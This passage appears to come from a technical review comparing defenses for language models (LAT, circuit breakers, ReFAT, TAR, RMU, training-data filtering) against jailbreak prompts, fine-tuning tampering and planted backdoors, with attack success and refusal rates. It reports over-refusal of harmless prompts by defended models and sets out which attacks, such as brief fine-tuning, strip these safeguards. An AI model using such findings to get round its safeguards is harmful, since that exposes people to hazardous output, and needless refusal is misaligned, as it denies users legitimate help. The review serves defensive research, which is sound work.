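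On Llama-3-8B, LAT allowed fewer successful GCG attacks than ReFAT (9.1% compared with 13.3%), but ReFAT allowed fewer successful PAIR attacks (11.5% compared with 20.7%). Removing the refusal direction directly produced the largest gap. This attack succeeded 53.3% of the time on the undefended model, 45.0% with LAT and 10.4% with ReFAT. ReFAT had an advantage on this test because it trains against almost the same intervention, but the result also shows that LAT's robustness carried over poorly to a simple change in activations that its adversary had not produced.

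*Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* compares circuit breakers, targeted LAT and ReFAT on Llama-3-8B, but omits the attack results for circuit breakers because the model's replies were so often repetitive or meaningless. In its tests, PAIR succeeded 11.3% of the time against targeted LAT and 23.9% against ReFAT, the reverse of the order Yu and colleagues found. An attack that adapts its prompts by random search succeeded against targeted LAT 12.9% of the time on HarmBench requests but 67.0% on those from AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests, so a low rate on one collection is weak evidence of a low rate on another.

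None of these newer jailbreak comparisons reports attack rates for both LAT and RR. The test by Li and colleagues is still the better source for those rates, even though its group of testers changed.

### Costs to ordinary users

A defense can lower the attack success rate by refusing more requests, so its effect on harmless requests matters as much as its resistance to attacks. Li and colleagues invited optional comments on each model from their testers, and these reflect the impressions of a few people.

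Testers of RR complained mostly about gibberish. Once the model started producing it, it kept doing so, and testers had to restart the conversation or go back to an earlier point. One tester thought legitimate users would often be frustrated, because even a general question about what doctors do could end in gibberish. But that tester was describing a "virology" model, which may be the one trained with RMU.

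Testers saw little or no gibberish from the LAT model. Instead, it stopped partway through its answers and then refused to continue, sometimes even when the next question was harmless. One tester called all of the defended models too safe to be worth using. Another found the LAT model only slightly harder to break than ordinary Llama-3.

Measured refusal rates vary widely with the test. Zou and colleagues tested RR on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. *Breaking Circuit Breakers* (Thompson and Sklar, 2024) instead used OR-Bench, whose prompts are harmless but touch on sensitive subjects that models tend to refuse (Stanford AIMS Lab, *OR-Bench*). The table also includes results from the post-aware calibration paper on a smaller OR-Bench test, from Yu and colleagues on harmless prompts that sound risky (XSTest), and from Sheshadri and colleagues on their own set of harmless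 requests.

| Harmless prompts | Undefended | RR | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 2.2% refused | 6.2% | not tested |
| OR-Bench, large set | 4% | 38.5% | not tested |
| OR-Bench, 130 prompts | 10.0% | 13.3% | 44.6% |
| XSTest, 100 prompts | 2.8% | not tested | 2.0% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues' set | 0.0% | not tested | 0.2% |

For RR, the WildChat figure is probably closer to what a typical user would experience, while the 38.5% is more relevant to someone who often asks about subjects such as medicine or computer security. The large gap between the two OR-Bench results is harder to explain. The tests used different samples and graders, and the smaller one classified every reply as an answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal. Gibberish doesn't clearly fit any of these categories, so the 13.3% may miss some of RR's failures.

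LAT seems to have almost none of this problem on the two easier tests, but the problem is serious on OR-Bench. The undefended model complied with every request in Sheshadri and colleagues' set, which suggests the set contained few difficult cases. Yu and colleagues also found that LAT lowered Llama-3's MT-Bench score from 7.24 to 6.54, the largest drop among the defenses they tested on that model.

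One comparison does hold refusal rates equal. Zou and colleagues trained small classifiers to detect harm from the model's activations during generation and stop the output. They set the threshold so that the classifiers, like RR, refused 6.2% of the WildChat prompts. Across five tests, the average ASR was 32.6% without a defense, 6.8% with the better classifier and 3.1% with RR. The attacks did not try to fool the classifiers, however, so the result probably overstates how well they work. Even so, the better classifier achieved most of RR's reduction in ASR without changing the activations.

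### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger, such as an odd phrase. Someone can plant one by tampering with the training data. Backdoors are hard to remove because the trigger could be almost anything, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger cannot include it in the training examples. In earlier work that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, adversarial training sometimes strengthened a backdoor.

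Sheshadri and colleagues tested LAT on five models in which other researchers had planted backdoors. Each model normally behaved harmlessly but gave harmful answers when given its trigger. The researchers fine-tuned the models with DPO, either alone or with LAT, on a general dataset of harmful and harmless answers that did not include the triggers or any output from the backdoors.

A separate reward model then scored the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. For one backdoor, the score with the trigger present was −12.9 before training, −8.7 after DPO and 2.7 after DPO with LAT. Without the trigger, the two trained models scored almost the same, at 4.4 and 4.3. LAT therefore removed most of the visible effect of the backdoor without making ordinary answers noticeably less safe, and it lowered the MMLU score by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone.

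The other backdoors followed the same pattern. For three of them, DPO alone left scores between −4.3 and −1.3, and adding LAT raised them to between 0.0 and 2.8. For the fifth, DPO alone made the backdoor slightly stronger, while DPO with LAT again succeeded. Training on approximate guesses at the triggers helped DPO in some cases, but DPO still did much worse than LAT without any guesses.

Backdoor removal is probably LAT's clearest advantage over ordinary fine-tuning, though the task was easier than it might be in practice because the developers knew roughly what the backdoor did, even if they didn't know what triggered it. A backdoor that made a model write subtly insecure code, for example, would give the adversary a much less obvious target. Another limitation is that all five models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

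Neither Zou and colleagues nor Tamirisa and colleagues report results on this task for RR or TAR, and none of the jailbreak comparisons above includes it. RR might help because it targets harmful output rather than particular prompts, but this is an untested guess.

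## Comparisons on fine-tuning attacks, and combined methods

Fine-tuning quickly undoes most of these defenses, including RR and LAT. TAR resists it better, but the TAR models that outside researchers tested had lost much of their general ability. Combining methods helps against some attacks. Leaving hazardous text out of a model's original training data gives the most durable protection in these tests.

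### Eight unlearning methods on one model

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight unlearning methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The methods included RMU, RR, TAR and a combination of RMU and LAT. They then ran 11 attacks on the resulting models. Five changed only the prompt, and the other six tampered with the model by perturbing its embeddings or activations, deleting some of its weights or fine-tuning it.

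| Method | WMDP-Bio before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | MT-Bench (0 to 1) | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| RMU + LAT | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| RR | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The unlearning score in the last column measures how selectively a method suppressed the knowledge:

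(drop in WMDP-Bio − drop in general ability) / (original WMDP-Bio − 0.25)

General ability is a weighted average in which MT-Bench counts for half, and MMLU and AGIEval, another set of exam questions, count for a quarter each. A model that fell to random guessing on WMDP-Bio and kept all of its general ability would score 1. With RR, WMDP-Bio fell by 0.44 and general ability by 0.01, so the score is 0.43/0.45, or 0.96. With TAR, they fell by 0.42 and 0.38, so the score is 0.09.

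This formula uses only numbers from before the attacks, so RR's first place does not measure tamper resistance. O'Brien and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as finding that circuit breaking is the state of the art in tamper resistance. After the best tampering attack, RR's WMDP-Bio score was 0.66, and five of the other seven methods had lower scores. RR resisted prompt attacks well. The best one raised its score by only 0.02, compared with 0.08 for RMU.

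The fine-tuning attacks used at most 50 steps. In one of them, a single step on 64 passages of harmless biology text raised WMDP-Bio scores by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. Such a quick recovery is strong evidence against the general claim that unlearning methods remove knowledge from a model.

Che and colleagues also attacked nine released chat models, including the refusal-trained versions of RR, LAT and TAR, and found that tampering could get past the safeguards of all nine.

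Tampering tests may also be useful for models whose weights stay private. On 64 of 65 unlearned models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. Fine-tuning also took much less compute than GCG, which needed thousands of passes through the model. When the UK AI Security Institute added its own prompt attack, fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. So a developer could use a short fine-tuning run as a cautious estimate of what unknown prompts might extract, at least for models like these.

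### What TAR resists, and what it costs

In their own tests, Tamirisa and colleagues ran 26 fine-tuning attacks on the biology version of TAR, most of them 500 steps long. They varied the data, the optimizer, the learning rate and the number of weights the attacker could change. The average WMDP-Bio score after an attack was 35.2%, compared with 64.9% for RMU and 70.5% for the undefended model. TAR was trained against simulated attacks of only 64 steps, so its resistance carried over to much longer attacks.

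TAR was less resistant to attacks of a different kind, such as fine-tuning that updates only a small set of added weights, or that uses certain learning rates outside the range used in training. An early version also failed against attackers who fine-tuned first on harmless text and then on hazardous text. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio reached 58.7% after this attack, but only 29.7% once the researchers had added a short version of it to TAR's training. Developers can therefore patch a known weakness, but TAR, like ordinary adversarial training, depends on them to think of the right attacks.

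The method lowered MMLU accuracy from 67.3% to 54.7%. A version with less weight on tamper resistance kept MMLU accuracy at 62.5% and still held WMDP-Bio accuracy to 39.9% after attack, which looks like a better tradeoff for most purposes.

Tamirisa and colleagues compared the refusal version of TAR with RR. After five fine-tuning attacks, the average jailbreak success rate was 63.9% for TAR, 72.5% for ordinary Llama-3 and 84.8% for RR. Although RR does very well against jailbreak prompts, it was easier to jailbreak after fine-tuning than the Llama-3 model it started from. TAR's advantage over ordinary Llama-3 was modest, and TAR lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

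In tests by Che and colleagues, the TAR model scored 0.12 on MT-Bench, or 1.2 on the usual ten-point scale, and struggled to write fluently. They therefore consider its resistance to fine-tuning unremarkable. A model this impaired has little capability for an attacker to recover and is of little use to anyone else.

The evaluators trained TAR for 200 rounds against 16-step attacks, compared with the 750 rounds and 64-step attacks its developers used. This may not have put TAR at a disadvantage, because the evaluators also tested the developers' public model and reported whichever TAR model had the highest unlearning score, so the public one apparently did no better. TAR's MMLU accuracy in their test was 54%, almost the same as in the developers' paper. For the biology version, the developers had measured MMLU but not MT-Bench, which suggests that multiple-choice questions had missed much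 of the damage.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that certain prompts could get around TAR without fine-tuning, and that its resistance to 1,000-step fine-tuning attacks varied with the order of the attacker's training examples.

Tamirisa and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper. They traced the first problem to their retain set, which contained a significant amount of hazardous text, so TAR had learned to preserve it. After they cleaned the data and retrained the models, the weakness disappeared. The second problem came from a software fault that overrode their random seeds, so their test attacks presented examples only in orders already used in TAR's training. After they corrected the fault, TAR's resistance was consistent for 500 steps against nearly all attackers but still varied at 1,000.

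The reply seems to settle the first criticism and concedes the second. This leaves a narrower claim of resistance for about 500 steps, averaged over three repeats of each attack. Qi and colleagues had urged researchers to make similarly narrow claims, limited to well-defined attackers that they have tested rigorously.

### Released defenses against tuned attacks

According to a review cited in *TamperBench*, papers on tampering defenses often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps or more, but outside teams find that the best defenses last only several hundred steps.

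The benchmark's developers therefore ran eight fine-tuning attacks on each model, with 40 trials per attack to search for the best settings. They also ran one attack on the embeddings, without a search because of the compute it would need. From each search they kept the trial with the highest StrongREJECT score (on a scale from 0 to 1) among those that lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10% of its starting value. Without that limit, the search sometimes produced models that complied with everything but had lost most of their ability.

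The worst-case StrongREJECT score was above 0.74 for all 21 models. Five of these were released defenses built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Model | Worst-case StrongREJECT | Average refusal rate after malicious tampering | MMLU-Pro before tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.88 | 10% | about 45% |
| LAT, RR and ReFAT | above 0.74 | about 9% to 13% | at least 40% |
| CRL | 0.87 | about 9% to 13% | about 45% |
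| TAR | 0.76 | 38% | about 18% |

Models defended with LAT, RR, ReFAT or CRL refused about as rarely after tampering as the undefended model did. CRL helped a little against harmless fine-tuning, lowering the average score from the undefended model's 0.35 to 0.26.

TAR was the only one of the five that clearly kept some of its refusals, but it had again lost much of its ability. Its MMLU-Pro score was low partly because the model did not give its answer as a letter in 22% of cases. A more lenient grader raised the score to 24%, still far below the others. The size of TAR's advantage also depends on how StrongREJECT is run. With a small fine-tuned model as the grader, the average score after malicious attacks was 0.41 for TAR and 0.76 for undefended Llama-3, a much wider gap than in the table.

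The developers also trained some of the defenses themselves. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TAR lowered the average score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79, but it had no effect on the base version of Llama-3-8B or on Qwen3-8B. CRL's scores were within 0.04 of the undefended models' scores on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

Defenses did better against a restricted attacker, who could take at most 64 steps and whose data was only 2% harmful. Against this attack, a tuned and simplified version of TAR lowered the score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. A company that screens the data customers use to fine-tune its model might face this kind of attacker. Someone with a copy of the weights has no such limits, and under the full-strength attack, scores with the tuned defenses were still at least 0.82.

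A smaller set of tests covered larger models without added defenses. Fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93 and Qwen3-32B to 0.86, both higher than the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families. Larger models are evidently no harder to tamper with, but these tests do not show whether LAT, RR or TAR would work better on them.

### Adding LAT to RMU

LAT can also be added to an unlearning method. Sheshadri and colleagues tried this on Zephyr-7B with RMU and with gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict hazardous text badly. While the unlearning method trained the model on a hazardous passage, the adversary perturbed the model's activations to make that passage easier to predict.

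To test the result, they fine-tuned each model repeatedly on the same two hazardous passages, for up to 20 steps, and recorded its best score. Averaged over both methods and over biology and cybersecurity questions, this closed 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned and original models when unlearning did not use LAT, and 59.9% when it did. LAT therefore slowed relearning, though two passages were still enough to close more than half of the gap.

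The evidence is weaker for RMU alone. After relearning, its WMDP-Bio score was 50.3% without LAT and 43.0% with it, but the standard errors over three runs were 5.8 and 7.4 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. For gradient ascent, the scores were 63.0% without LAT and 55.4% with it, with smaller standard errors.

Che and colleagues found the reverse on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where RMU with LAT reached 0.64 after the best tampering attack and RMU alone reached 0.57. Most of this difference existed before the attack, when the combined model was at 0.32 and RMU alone was at 0.26. Tampering then raised them by almost the same amount, 0.32 and 0.31. LAT had left the unlearning less complete but had little effect on its resistance to tampering.

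The training settings may explain why RMU with LAT starts out weaker. Che and colleagues list the same layers, learning rate and loss weights for RMU with and without LAT. Since LAT's adversary works against the unlearning, the combination may need stronger settings to unlearn as much. Sheshadri and colleagues had tried perturbing several choices of layers and kept the one that worked best.

The attacks also differed greatly. An added method that slows relearning from two passages may not help against the strongest of several attacks, some of which used hundreds of passages. The base models differed too, and neither paper varies these factors one at a time. So far, there is some evidence that LAT delays relearning under a small attack, but none that it reduces relearning under the strongest attack.

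### Circuit breaking, LAT and filtered training data

O'Brien and colleagues combined LAT with circuit breaking on 6.9-billion-parameter models they had trained from scratch. To limit shortcuts on the test, they used only the 868 WMDP-Bio questions that other models couldn't guess from the answer choices alone. They also used a version of the test in which the model judges each answer without seeing the others.

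Circuit breaking did about equally well with and without LAT, although the combination tended to resist some prompt attacks more strongly. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles quickly undid both versions, so the biology knowledge must have survived the training meant to scramble it.

TAR may be more robust in this respect. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned their biology model on economics text, its WMDP-Bio score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%, while its accuracy in economics improved by 5 percentage points. However, they used a tenth of the learning rate that O'Brien and colleagues did, which made the test milder. They also warn that a user whose data happens to include hazardous text could end up with a generally poor model, because TAR models tend to lose other abilities when they resist an attack.

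O'Brien and colleagues instead propose keeping the knowledge out of the model in the first place. Their filter flags any training document that contains at least two terms from a list of hazardous biology vocabulary. The strict version discards every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. A milder version, used only in the final phase of training, passes flagged documents to a classifier that decides which to discard. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model, and the researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology.

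The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. That is more than ten times what circuit breaking withstood, with or without LAT. Harmless fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. Attacks on their activations raised multiple-choice scores, but not when the models had to judge each answer separately. The researchers therefore suspect that these attacks taught the models tricks for multiple-choice questions.

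Developers must filter data before training, so filtering cannot repair an existing model. The researchers also deliberately kept the models in this study weak, stopping training once the unfiltered one reached about 50% on WMDP-Bio. A more capable model might infer some of the missing knowledge from related material, but the researchers did not test this.

Filtering also cannot stop a model from using information in its prompt. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested their models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, but those that also had circuit breakers mostly failed even then. Adding circuit breakers also made filtered models more resistant to prompts containing worked examples and to attacks on their activations.

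The two defenses therefore cover different weaknesses, but an attacker can exploit both at once. Every model failed when the researchers fine-tuned it and then gave it the relevant text. This is expected, because fine-tuning disables the circuit breaker and the text supplies the knowledge that filtering left out. O'Brien and colleagues add that this attack may have limited practical use, because someone who can find the text could read it without the model.
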